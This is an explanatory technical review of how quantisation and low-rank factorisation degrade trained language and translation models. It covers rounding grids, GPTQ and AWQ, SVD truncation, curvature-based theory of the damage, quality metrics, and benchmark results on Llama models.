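# How quantisation and low-rank compression degrade trained language and translation models, and how training can reduce the damage

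## What quantisation and factorisation do to a trained network

Quantisation and low-rank factorisation both make a trained neural network smaller. Quantisation stores each of the network's numbers in fewer bits. Low-rank factorisation keeps the same precision but replaces a large matrix with the product of two thinner matrices, which together hold fewer numbers. Engineers use both methods on language and translation models, chiefly to make them fit into less memory and run faster. The compressed network computes something slightly different from the original, and how much worse its output becomes depends on the method, the degree of compression, and how the developers trained the original network.

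Most of the arithmetic in a language or translation model takes place in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies a row of numbers X by a matrix W and adds a fixed row b to give the output Z = XW + b. The entries of W are the layer's weights, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. X and Z are activations, the numbers that pass through the network, and they change with every input. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its training loss is the average, over many tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The training algorithm, called an optimiser, adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce this loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the steps.

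The 175 billion weights of GPT-3 take up 326 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which was more than any single graphics processor could hold at the time, according to *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022). Size also slows a model down, because it has to fetch its weights from memory again for each new token it writes. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), this memory traffic limits the speed in typical use.

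### Rounding to a grid

The simplest kind of quantisation is symmetric round-to-nearest. Marie and Fujita (2025) describe the usual method in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*. For b bits, it divides the largest magnitude among the weights by 2^(b−1) − 1 to get the step, or scale. It then divides every weight by the step and rounds to the nearest whole number. The file stores these whole numbers, at b bits each, and the step once. When the network runs, it multiplies each whole number by the step to recover an approximate weight.

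At 4 bits the divisor is 7 and the whole numbers run from −7 to 7; at 8 bits they run from −127 to 127. Suppose the row of weights that feeds one output of a layer is (0.70, −0.32, 0.10, 0.02). The largest magnitude is 0.70, so the step is 0.70/7 = 0.1 and the row is rounded to (0.7, −0.3, 0.1, 0), which is close to the original. If the row also contained a fifth weight of 7.0, the step for all five weights would be 1, which is ten times coarser.

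| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 7.0 |
| Whole number, step 0.1 | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 | (absent) |
| Recovered weight | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | (absent) |
| Whole number, step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Recovered weight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Rounding leaves the large weight unchanged, sets three of the four small weights to zero, and makes the fourth 43% too large. In general, rounding changes a weight by at most half a step. The largest value in a row sets the step size, and therefore the maximum error for every other value in that row.

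The next layer receives only the sums that the weights produce. With an input of 1 in each position, the four small weights originally add up to 0.50. After rounding with step 0.1 they still add up to 0.50, because the errors on the second and fourth weights happen to cancel; with step 1 they add up to 1. Better quantisers exploit this kind of cancellation. GPTQ, introduced by Frantar and colleagues, runs a small sample of text (the calibration data) through the network and looks for rounded weights that keep each layer's output, rather than each weight, close to the original. It quantises a matrix column by column, and after each column it adjusts the weights that are still unrounded to offset the error just made. GPTQ reduced 175-billion-weight models to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four hours on one processor, with a small rise in loss. Earlier work had managed only plain rounding on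 models of that size, which worked at 8 bits but failed at lower widths. GPTQ does not solve the problem of the 7.0, though, because, as Jokar argues, the range that the grid must span is a property of the grid, and better rounding does not narrow it.

A more direct remedy is to give each small group of weights its own scale. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) describes the common arrangement, which divides each row into groups of consecutive weights and computes a separate step for each group. If the 7.0 falls into a different group, the four small weights keep their step of 0.1. A typical group has 128 weights. With a 16-bit scale for each group, the overhead is an eighth of a bit per weight, so "4-bit" storage takes 4.125 bits per weight. Smaller groups limit the damage to fewer weights but need more storage for scales.

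Quantisers often refine the grid in one of two ways. Some add a zero point, a whole number that stands for zero, so that the grid can cover a range that isn't centred on zero. *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025) recommends symmetric grids for weights, which tend to centre on zero, and shifted grids for activations that are never negative. Other quantisers space the levels unevenly. The 4-bit NF4 format, for instance, has levels that are closer together where weights with a bell-shaped distribution are most common.

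The weight-only quantisation described so far keeps the activations at 16 bits, and the network converts the weights back to 16 bits before it multiplies. With 4-bit weights this is called W4A16, and it saves storage and memory traffic. W4A4 also reduces the activations to 4 bits, by the same scaling and rounding, so the hardware can do the multiplications in low precision. According to Jokar, this helps most when the model reads a long prompt or serves many users at once, because arithmetic is then the bottleneck. W4A4 is much harder than W4A16 because activations in language models tend to contain outliers, a few values far larger than the rest, and each outlier affects its neighbours as the 7.0 did in the example. The size of these outliers depends partly on how the developers trained the model.

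### Replacing a matrix by two thinner ones

Factorisation starts from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any m × n matrix W as a product U S Vᵀ. The columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors, and S is a diagonal matrix whose entries, the singular values, are non-negative and in descending order. This product is a sum of terms, each of which takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a singular value and outputs the result along one direction in the output space. Truncation to rank r keeps only the r terms with the largest singular values. The truncated matrix has the smallest total squared error of any rank-r approximation to W, equal to the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

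In *Language Model Compression with Weighted Low-Rank Factorization*, Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022) show that factorisation replaces the product XW with (XUS)Vᵀ, which is two smaller linear layers in a row. The first has the matrix US, with m × r entries, and the second has Vᵀ, with r × n. Storage therefore changes from mn numbers to r(m + n), which is a saving only if r is below mn/(m + n), a condition that *Compressing What Matters* (2026) derives. For a 1,000 × 4,000 matrix the limit is 800. For a square matrix it is half the width, so discarding the smaller half of the singular values reduces accuracy without saving any storage.

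How much accuracy is lost depends on how the singular values fall off. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix might have singular values of 10, 4, 2 and 1, whose squares add up to 121. At rank 2 the two factors hold 16 numbers, the same as the original. At rank 1 they hold 8, and the truncation discards 21 of the 121, or about 17%. If the four singular values were 5.5 each, their squares would also add up to 121, but rank 1 would discard 75%. The first matrix is far easier to factorise, although both have the same size and overall magnitude.

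A small error in the matrix can still do large harm to the model. Hsu and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older language model, after training it to judge how similar two sentences are. They sorted the singular values of every layer into ten groups by size, removed one group at a time from all layers together, and measured the performance. Removing the group with the smallest values hurt performance about as much as removing the group with the second-largest. The squared error counts all weights equally, although some evidently matter more to the task than others. Their method weights the error by an estimate of how strongly the loss depends on each row of the matrix.

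### Measuring size and quality

The compression ratio is the original size in bytes divided by the compressed size. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 gives a nominal ratio of 4, but the actual ratio is somewhat lower. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights, with more than 90% stored at 4.25 bits each and the rest at higher precision. The file takes 60.8 GiB (a GiB is 1,024³ bytes). At 16 bits per weight it would take about 218 GiB, so the ratio is 3.6. This is enough for the model to fit on a single 80 GB processor.

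Papers on factorisation often measure compression differently. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) reports the share of numbers kept, r(m + n)/mn, which *AA-SVD* (2026) calls the compression ratio. In the *AA-SVD* example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 512 goes from 16.8 million numbers to 4.2 million. The share kept is 0.25 (the paper prints 0.125) and the ratio in bytes is 4. Other papers report the share removed. When Hsu and colleagues keep the largest 30% of the singular values of a square matrix, they remove about 40% of its numbers, a ratio of only 1.7. To match the nominal ratio of 4-bit storage by truncation alone, a square matrix must lose seven-eighths of its singular values, as in the *AA-SVD* example. Any comparison of quantisation and factorisation must hold the bytes equal.

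The most common measure of a language model's quality is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token on text that the model did not see in training. Lower is better. A loss of 2.57 gives a perplexity of e^2.57, or about 13.1, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. If compression raises the loss by 0.10, perplexity rises to about 14.4, an increase of about 10.5% that would be the same from any starting point. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into the same tokens, as a model and its own compressed version do. Many studies also report accuracy on multiple-choice questions, since a small change in perplexity can be hard to translate into what a user would notice.

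BLEU is one of the scores used for translation. It measures the proportion of words in a machine translation, and of sequences of two, three and four words, that also occur in a human reference translation. It combines the four proportions and lowers the score if the output is too short. The usual scale runs from 0 to 100. BLEU takes little compute, but it doesn't measure meaning. If the reference is "The doctor arrived late", the output "The physician came late" matches it only in the words "the" and "late", and in no longer sequence, although the two sentences mean the same.

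COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, built it on a multilingual language model that reads the source sentence, the machine translation and the reference together. They tested how often each metric ranked pairs of English–German translations from a 2019 competition as human judges had, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is as many disagreements as agreements. BLEU reached 0.25 and their best version of COMET reached 0.43, a clear improvement, though COMET still disagreed with the judges on many sentences. Marie and Fujita warn that the absolute scores have no fixed meaning and that COMET can rate an empty or untranslated output highly. Scores for different language pairs also lack a common scale, so averaging them makes little sense. The safest use is to compare a model with its compressed version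 on one language pair at a time.

### Compressing after training or during it

Post-training quantisation (PTQ) quantises a trained model without retraining it. According to Frantar and colleagues, this takes only a few thousand data samples and a few hours of computation, though plain rounding needs no data. Quantisation-aware training (QAT) includes the rounding in training. The network uses rounded weights in each forward pass, the computation that turns an input into a prediction, so the loss includes the damage from rounding and the optimiser can move the weights to where rounding does less harm. Rounding makes this adjustment difficult because optimisers rely on the effects of slight changes to the weights, and a slight change to a weight does not change its rounded value. The usual solution is to ignore the rounding when computing how to adjust the weights, and to keep a full-precision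 copy of the weights that accumulates the adjustments.

Post-training quantisation (PTQ) takes less compute than quantisation-aware training (QAT) and remains the default for people who compress somebody else's model. Developers who compress their own models can also use QAT. OpenAI used quantised weights in the later stages of training the gpt-oss models, and Jokar finds other large 4-bit models released in 2025 and 2026 whose documentation reports QAT.

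Factorisation allows the same choice, and a common middle course is to truncate first and then train a little more. Hsu and colleagues kept a third of the ranks in BERT's linear layers, which cut the whole model from 109.5 million weights to 66.5 million. Its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, fell from 84.1 to 42.9. Further training on the tasks raised it to 80.1. A figure for the damage done by factorisation therefore means little unless we know whether it was measured before or after further training.

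### Equal before compression, unequal after

Developers normally choose between training recipes by the loss or benchmark scores of the finished, uncompressed model. Experiments show that the better model can become the worse one after compression, and that two equally good models can lose different amounts of quality.

Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, trained the same architecture with different optimisers and applied plain W4A4 rounding, with one scale per row, to models that had the same loss on held-out text. At 1.5 billion weights, they compared AdamW, the standard optimiser, with two newer ones, Shampoo and Muon, all at a loss of 2.57. After quantisation, average accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks was 63.88% for Shampoo, 62.51% for AdamW and 47.75% for Muon, where blind guessing would score about 33%. Yet when each model ran to the end of its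 training, Muon's was the most accurate before quantisation. The 16-point gap between Shampoo and Muon is large for models with equal loss, though the test used 4-bit activations and no groups, and a gentler quantiser might well narrow it.

The effect also appears when the optimiser stays the same and only the weights are quantised. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, trained a small model at several learning rates and quantised its weights with GPTQ. Rates of 0.001 and 0.003 led to similar loss at full precision, but the model trained at 0.003 had lower loss at both 3 and 4 bits. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, took an existing model with a billion weights and ran only the last stretch of its training twice, once with the ordinary optimiser and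 once with a variant that favours weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. Before quantisation, the ordinary version averaged 43.2 on a set of benchmarks and the other version 42.9. Under 4-bit quantisation, the second version lost 40% less performance than the first.

The row containing 7.0 shows how equally good networks can respond differently to compression. Dividing that weight by ten and multiplying the activation it meets by ten leaves the layer's output unchanged for every input, so the loss is also unchanged. But the row becomes (0.70, −0.32, 0.10, 0.02, 0.70), its step returns to 0.1, and weight-only rounding barely changes it. If the activations must also be reduced to 4 bits, the difficulty moves to them. Jokar surveys dozens of methods that apply rescalings and rotations of this kind to finished models before rounding them. Two training recipes can likewise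 produce equally good networks whose weights are laid out very differently. They can also produce networks that compute different functions, with the same loss where training stopped but different losses at the nearby weights that compression produces.

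## Theory of why the same compression error harms some networks more

Compression moves a network from its trained weights w to nearby weights w + Δ, where Δ lists the error in each weight. If the errors are small, a Taylor expansion estimates the change in the loss L:

L(w + Δ) − L(w) ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

The gradient g holds the slope of the loss along each weight. Training drives these slopes towards zero, so the first term is usually small in a finished network. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. The damage therefore depends on the size of the error and on how sharply the loss curves in that error's direction. Suppose two networks each have two weights, zero gradient and a diagonal Hessian, with diagonal entries of 1 and 1 in the first network and 100 and 1 in the second. An error of 0.1 in the first weight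 raises the loss by ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005 in the first network and by 0.5 in the second. The same error in the second weight raises the loss by 0.005 in both.

This account predates today's language models. *Towards the Limit of Network Quantization* (2016) estimated the damage from quantisation as a sum of squared weight errors, each multiplied by the corresponding diagonal entry of the Hessian H.

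### The average damage from rounding

Suppose that rounding to a grid with step s produces errors that are independent of one another and uniformly distributed between −s/2 and s/2. Each error then has a mean of zero and a mean square of s²/12. The gradient term averages out to zero, and so do the products of errors in two different weights, which leaves only the diagonal of H:

expected rise in loss ≈ ½ × (s²/12) × Tr(H) = s²·Tr(H)/24

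The trace Tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. It equals the sum of the eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. *Q-PACE* (2026) derives the same kind of formula for zero-mean errors in general. In floating-point formats, the error grows with the magnitude of the weight, so the curvature along large weights matters more.

Going from 4 bits to 3 cuts the grid's positive levels from 7 to 3, so the step size grows by a factor of 7/3 and the predicted damage by (7/3)², or about 5.4.

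| Bits per weight | Positive levels | Step, if the largest weight is 1 | Predicted damage relative to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 127 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.143 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.333 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 49 |

Suppose that two networks have the same loss and the same rounding steps, but the second has four times the trace. If 4-bit rounding raises the first network's loss by 0.02, it should raise the second's by 0.08, increasing perplexity by about 2% and 8% respectively. At 3 bits, the predicted rises in loss are 0.11 and 0.44, or about 12% and 55% in perplexity. The ratio between the rises in loss is still four, but the gap between the networks, which few users would notice at 4 bits, is now serious.

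The Hessian H of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody computes it in full. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimate its trace by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v with entries of +1 or −1, which requires only the product Hv. *HAWQ-V2* (2019) used such estimates on image networks to give more bits to the blocks with the larger average trace.

The trace measures the average effect of random errors. *HeRo-Q* (2026) analyses the worst case, in which the error points along the direction of greatest curvature and the loss rises by half the largest eigenvalue times the squared length of Δ. Papers call both the trace and the largest eigenvalue sharpness, but the two can rank networks differently. A network of 1,000 weights with one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of 1 has a trace of 1,099. Another with 1,000 eigenvalues of 2 has a trace of 2,000, so random errors harm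 it more on average, but its worst-case loss increase is one-fiftieth as large for an error of the same length.

### Where the formula fails

A Taylor expansion is accurate only when errors are small. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024) tested how small they must be in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*. According to their theorem, perplexity rises by approximately Σ αₗtₗ², summed over layers, where tₗ² is the squared error in layer l as a share of the layer's total squared size, and αₗ is a constant that does not depend on the quantiser. On Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions matched the measured perplexity well from 8 bits down to about 3, but not below. The 49 in the last row of the table is therefore not a reliable forecast. *VisionMX* (2026) adds that the expansion can also fail when an error moves an activation across a point where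 a function is not smooth. The estimate can be too high or too low, though Watts and colleagues found it was usually too high on fine-tuned models.

Most quantisation methods assume that training has reached a point of zero gradient, as *Align, Then Correct* (2026) notes, but *VisionMX* argues that pretraining alone does not ensure this. Malinovskii and colleagues can drop the assumption if the rounding errors have zero mean, because the gradient term then vanishes on average. But a developer normally rounds a model only once, and in a single rounding the gradient term typically has a size of about s‖g‖/√12, where s is the rounding step and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The gradient term grows with s, while the curvature term grows with s², so a leftover gradient matters most at high bit widths, where the total damage is small.

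The assumption of unbiased, independent errors is the least realistic. At 2 bits, plain rounding sets every weight smaller than half the largest one to zero, so each of these weights has an error of exactly minus its own value. GPTQ is designed to make errors offset one another, so the formula overestimates the damage. Errors can also combine harmfully. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) tested a model on induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. With activations at 3 bits, the model kept 0.1% of its accuracy, compared with 68% when random noise of the same size replaced the rounding errors. Keeping the size of each error but randomising its sign gave the same result as the noise, so the harm came almost entirely from the pattern of the errors rather than their size. However, *Why Does Post-Training Quantization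 Work?* (2026) found that the errors in a trained network partly cancel across layers.

### The error from truncation

Low-rank factorisation also changes the weights, so the same expansion applies, with Δ equal to minus the discarded part of the matrix. The squared size of this error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values, which is the minimum for any given rank by the Eckart–Young theorem.

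A 4 × 12 matrix holds 48 numbers, while the two factors of its rank-2 approximation hold 32. If the matrix has singular values of 10, 5, 2 and 1, their squares add up to 130, and the approximation keeps 125 of this, or 96%. If the four singular values were equal, it would keep 50%.

A common summary of this difference is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. *NuMuon* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to follow weight matrices during training. The first matrix has a stable rank of 130/100 = 1.3, and the matrix with equal singular values has a stable rank of 4. Truncating a matrix to rank r keeps at most a fraction r/(stable rank) of its squared size, so a high stable rank rules out accurate truncation to a low rank, but a low stable rank doesn't guarantee it. For example, the singular values (10, 5.48, 0,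 0) and (10, 3.16, 3.16, 3.16) both give a stable rank of 1.3, but truncation to rank 2 keeps all of the squared size in the first case and only 85% in the second. This may partly explain why the Muon-trained models in *NuMuon*, which had low stable ranks, tolerated moderate truncation but deteriorated quickly at higher compression ratios.

The trace formula assumes random error, so it does not apply to truncation, where the error lies entirely along the discarded directions. The damage from truncation depends on the curvature along those directions.

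### Errors on a layer's outputs

Because the full Hessian is impractical to compute, most quantisers minimise something simpler, the error in each layer's outputs. Papers on quantisation usually write inputs as columns, so a layer computes WX and the squared output error is ‖(W − Ŵ)X‖², where Ŵ is the compressed matrix. Suppose an output depends on two inputs with typical sizes of 10 and 0.1. An error of 0.05 in the first weight changes the output by 0.5, while the same error in the second changes it by 0.005, so the squared output errors differ by a factor of 10,000. Correlations between inputs also affect the output error. If the two inputs were always equal, weight errors of +0.05 and −0.05 would cancel.

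*WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the average output error as tr((W − Ŵ)Σ(W − Ŵ)ᵀ). The matrix Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the input vectors x, so it reflects both the sizes of the inputs and their correlations.

A weight affects the loss only through its layer's outputs, so by the chain rule, the curvature of the loss along the weights combines two factors, Σ and the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. *Up or Down?* (2020) simplified the second factor until only the squared output error remained, which a quantiser can minimise without knowledge of the later layers. *Align, Then Correct* describes how to approximate both factors from calibration data. If the second factor is ignored, equal output errors in two layers, or in two networks, can still raise the loss by different amounts.

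The theorem of Malinovskii and colleagues seems to conflict with this, since it uses only the error in the weights. They assume that the curvature within a layer is roughly the same in every direction. If it were exactly the same, GPTQ would not benefit from steering errors towards harmless directions, but it does. The assumption is safer when errors are spread over all directions, because then only the average curvature matters.

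Factorisation also benefits from minimising the output error. The best approximation at a given rank comes from truncating WΣ^½ instead of W, where Σ^½ is the matrix whose square is Σ, and then undoing the multiplication by Σ^½. A matrix that compresses poorly by itself can therefore compress well on the inputs it receives. For example, if W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, its singular values are both 1, and a rank-1 approximation keeps half its squared size. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have typical sizes of 10 and 0.1, the singular values of WΣ^½ are 10 and 0.1, and a rank-1 approximation keeps 99.99% of the squared output.

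### Three properties that training can change

Three properties in the formulas depend on training: the sharpness of the loss, the range of the numbers to be rounded, and the spread of the singular values.

Jokar measures range by the crest factor c, the largest magnitude in a group divided by the group's root mean square. It is 1 if all magnitudes are equal, and it cannot exceed √G in a group of G numbers. Inserting the step into s²/12 gives the squared rounding error as a share of the group's squared size:

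t² ≈ c² / (12(2^(b−1) − 1)²)

With a crest factor of 3, the quantisation error as a share of the weights' squared size is 1.5% at 4 bits and 8.3% at 3 bits. With a crest factor of 6.6, which Jokar calculates for a group of 128 with a single outlier, it is 7.4% at 4 bits. Truncation can match these errors only if the singular values fall steeply. At a compression ratio of 4, a square matrix keeps an eighth of its singular values, and these would have to carry 98.5% of the squared size to match an error of 1.5%.

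Sharpness and range can trade off against each other. Multiplying all the weights of a layer by 10 and dividing its inputs by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. The curvature along those weights falls 100-fold and the step grows tenfold, so s²·Tr(H) stays the same. A low trace is therefore evidence of robustness only if the step is also known. Watts and colleagues likewise caution that sharpness can depend on how the weights express the network's function. A training method that halves the trace does not reduce s²·Tr(H) if it also makes the largest weight in each group 41% larger, because the squared step then doubles.

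Range and singular values are independent of each other, as four small matrices with the same total squared size show:

| 4 × 4 matrix | Crest factor of each row | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Entries of ½ and −½, with perpendicular rows | 1 | 4 |
| 1s in the first column, 0s elsewhere | 2 | 1 |
| 1s on the diagonal, 0s elsewhere | 2 | 4 |

Rounding would introduce no error in any of the four matrices because their entries are so simple. If the rows also contained small entries, quantisation would round those with a step twice as large in the last two matrices. A suitable rotation of the input coordinates turns the third matrix into the first and the fourth into the second. The rotation makes the entries in each row more equal in magnitude but leaves every singular value unchanged, so it helps quantisation but not factorisation. According to Jokar, a random rotation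 reduces the crest factor of a length-d vector with outliers from the order of √d to the order of √(log d).

A flatter loss also does not imply that the singular values fall off quickly. The trace averages the curvature over all directions, but truncation removes particular ones, and the loss may curve steeply along those even if it is flat on average. This is consistent with the BERT experiment of Hsu and colleagues, in which the smallest singular values mattered about as much as the second-largest group. Conversely, an optimiser that concentrates each matrix in a few directions may not change the matrix's outliers or the curvature of the loss.

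### What the proofs guarantee

Recent proofs about quantisation mostly bound the error in one layer's outputs. In *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025) proved that GPTQ is identical to an algorithm Babai published in 1986 when it processes the weights from last to first. The outputs a layer can produce with rounded weights form a lattice, a regular pattern of points whose shape depends on the inputs. The quantiser has to find a lattice point near the original output. Finding the nearest point is infeasible for large layers, but Babai's algorithm rounds one weight at a time and guarantees that the squared error for each output is at most ¼Σ sⱼ²dⱼ. Here sⱼ is the quantisation step for weight j, and dⱼ is the part of input j's squared size that the inputs of the weights still to be rounded cannot reproduce. With small steps, the average squared error is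 a third of this bound.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, each with a mean square of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Plain rounding gives an average squared output error of 2 × s²/12. GPTQ can offset most of the first weight's error by adjusting the second, which leaves 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the squared error from the first weight. The total is 1.19 × s²/12, or about 40% less.

The guarantee fails if GPTQ's adjustments push a weight outside the grid's range, because GPTQ then clips the weight to the nearest level. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases in which a rounded weight overshoots the original range by on the order of √N steps, where N is the number of inputs. For N = 4,096, √N is 64, while a 4-bit grid has only 7 positive levels. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average correct, reduces the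 overshoot to the order of √(log N). *OptRot* (2025) gives a probabilistic bound for GPTQ with random rounding. This bound depends on the range of the weights and on how evenly the Hessian's main directions spread over the coordinates. Clipping may matter less in newer 4-bit formats, which give each group of 16 or 32 weights its own scale. Chen and colleagues regard these formats as essentially free of clipping.

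Lifar and colleagues calculated the fewest bits per weight with which any quantiser can reach a given output error, assuming the weights follow a bell-shaped distribution. GPTQ uses the same step size for every column of the weight matrix, so for unfavourable inputs it can exceed this limit by arbitrarily many bits. Their method, WaterSIC, varies the step size between columns and stays within 0.255 bits of the limit for any inputs.

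GPTQ needs more bits than WaterSIC after a random rotation, but the gap is much smaller on real layers than in the worst case (Li, 2026, *How Much Does Random Rotation Help GPTQ?*). The worst-case gap is 2 to 5 bits per weight for inputs whose Σ has the same ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue as in real layers. On 96 layers from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, the median gap was 0.04 bits and the maximum 0.36. In the worst case, a sizeable fraction of the input directions carries almost all the energy. Real layers have a few very large directions and a fairly even remainder, and rotation removes most of the extra bits that such outliers would otherwise require.

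These results concern fine quantisation grids and variable-length storage, which uses fewer bits for common values than for rare ones. Li warns against applying them to ordinary 4-bit integers, which all take the same space. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (2026) questions whether variable-length storage is practical for running models on graphics processors, and excludes rates of roughly 0.5 to 2 bits from its analysis. The theory is therefore weakest at the low bit widths where trained networks differ most.

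For factorisation, the Eckart–Young theorem shows that truncation already minimises the squared error on a layer's weights for a given rank, or on its outputs if one truncates WΣ^½. The newer proofs by Dolatabadi and colleagues show that their optimiser converges and that each of its updates has limited rank, but they do not bound the loss after truncation. For quantisation, Zhang and colleagues describe a direct guarantee on perplexity or task accuracy as an open problem.

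## Benchmarks of how much quality finished language models lose

Most published measurements of compression damage come from applying several compressors to the same finished model and comparing the results. The model is usually from Meta's Llama family, and the score is usually perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Before compression, Llama 2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 and its predecessor, LLaMA-7B, has 5.68. Both models have about 7 billion weights.

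### How GPTQ and AWQ choose the rounded weights

GPTQ first uses the calibration text to estimate Σ, the average of xxᵀ over a layer's inputs x. A column of the weight matrix holds all the weights that multiply one input, with one weight for each output. For each column q in turn, GPTQ does the following:

1. It rounds every weight in the column to the nearest level of the grid.
2. It records each weight's error e, the value before rounding minus the value after.
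3. In each row, it changes every weight j that it has not yet rounded by −e·Pⱼq/Pqq. Here P is the inverse of the part of Σ that covers column q and the columns still to come.

Step 3 makes the change that best cancels the error's effect on the layer's output. For example, suppose a row holds the weights 0.34 and 0.23, the step is 0.1, and the two inputs each have a mean square of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The first weight rounds to 0.3, with an error of 0.04. GPTQ adds 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 to the second weight, which becomes 0.266 and rounds to 0.3. Plain rounding would have given 0.2. GPTQ leaves the second weight 0.07 from its original value instead of 0.03, but the mean squared error of the output is 0.0015, compared with 0.0047 for plain rounding.

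AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) rescales the weights before plain rounding. It multiplies the weight columns applied to large activations by a factor greater than 1 and divides those activations by the same factor. Suppose the rounding step is 0.1 and a weight of 0.26 is applied to a large activation. Direct rounding gives 0.3, an error of 0.04. If AWQ doubles the weight to 0.52, the result rounds to 0.5. Because the activation is halved, this is equivalent to a weight of 0.25, an error of 0.01. The method works as long as the enlarged weights do not raise the largest magnitude in their group, which would increase the step. AWQ tries a range of factors on the calibration data and keeps those that give the smallest output error.

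### From 8 bits to 2

*Dobi-SVD* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) compared its factorisation method with GPTQ and with bitsandbytes, a software library that rounds without GPTQ's corrections. *SAES-SVD* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPTQ at 3 bits. The last column of the table gives the rise in loss, assuming an uncompressed perplexity of 5.47.

| Quantiser | Bits per weight | Perplexity | Rise in loss |
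|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 5.47 | 0 |
| bitsandbytes | 8 | 5.87 | 0.07 |
| bitsandbytes | 4 | 6.97 | 0.24 |
| GPTQ (Dobi-SVD paper) | 4 | 5.86 | 0.07 |
| GPTQ (Dobi-SVD paper) | 3 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| GPTQ (SAES-SVD paper) | 3 | 10.17 | 0.62 |

Wang and colleagues do not make clear whether their GPTQ results are for Llama 2-7B or LLaMA-7B. If they are for LLaMA-7B, loss rises by 0.03 at 4 bits and 0.35 at 3 bits. Going from 4 bits to 3 therefore multiplies the rise in loss by about 6 or about 11, depending on the model, whereas the larger rounding step alone would multiply it by 5.4. The two results for 3-bit GPTQ also differ widely, which may be due to group size and calibration text, since both affect GPTQ.

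The 8-bit result looks too high, because by the same theory rounding weights to 8 bits should do less than a hundredth of the damage that rounding them to 4 bits does. Part of the 0.07 may come from the activations, which the library's 8-bit mode also rounds, or from a difference in how the papers measured perplexity.

Quantising to 3 bits also lowers task scores. Hu and colleagues report that Llama 2-7B with 3-bit GPTQ has an average accuracy of 0.39 on seven multiple-choice tests, compared with about 0.55 for the uncompressed model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.51 with 3-bit GPTQ, compared with about 0.60 uncompressed.

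At 2 bits, GPTQ fails almost completely on models of this size. *Differentiable Bit-Widths* (Kang and Ryu, 2026) reports average accuracy on eight tests, six multiple-choice and two that ask for the last word of a passage. Random guessing would average about 25%. Llama 2-7B scores 63.2% uncompressed and 29.3% with 2-bit GPTQ, even with a separate scale for every 128 weights. On one of the last-word tests, its accuracy falls from 73.9% to 8.1%. OmniQuant, which tunes its grid and rescalings by training on calibration data, raises the 2-bit average to 40.9%, which is still a severe loss.

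### Why plain truncation fails

In Dobi-SVD, AA-SVD and Complete-SVD, the "ratio" is the share of numbers kept in the factorised layers, while in SAES-SVD it is the share removed. Keeping 80% of the numbers gives a compression ratio of 1.25, keeping 60% gives 1.67 and keeping 40% gives 2.5.

Truncating the weight matrices can make a large language model unusable even at a compression ratio of 1.25. Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues (2026) found in *Complete-SVD* that it raised the perplexity of Llama 2-7B from 5.47 to 19,438 at this ratio and to 44,495 at 1.67. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so at 1.67 it did worse than a model that gives every token the same probability.

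Part of the problem is that two factors must be stored in place of each matrix, so at a compression ratio of 1.25 a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix keeps only 1,638 of its singular values. But the low rank alone does not explain the collapse. When Wang and colleagues truncated the outputs of each layer of LLaMA-7B instead of its weights, at the same ranks, perplexity rose only to 6.36, compared with 20,061 when the weights were truncated. The outputs therefore lie close to a space of few dimensions, and plain truncation of the weights keeps the wrong directions, namely those that the matrix amplifies most, even if the inputs rarely point that way.

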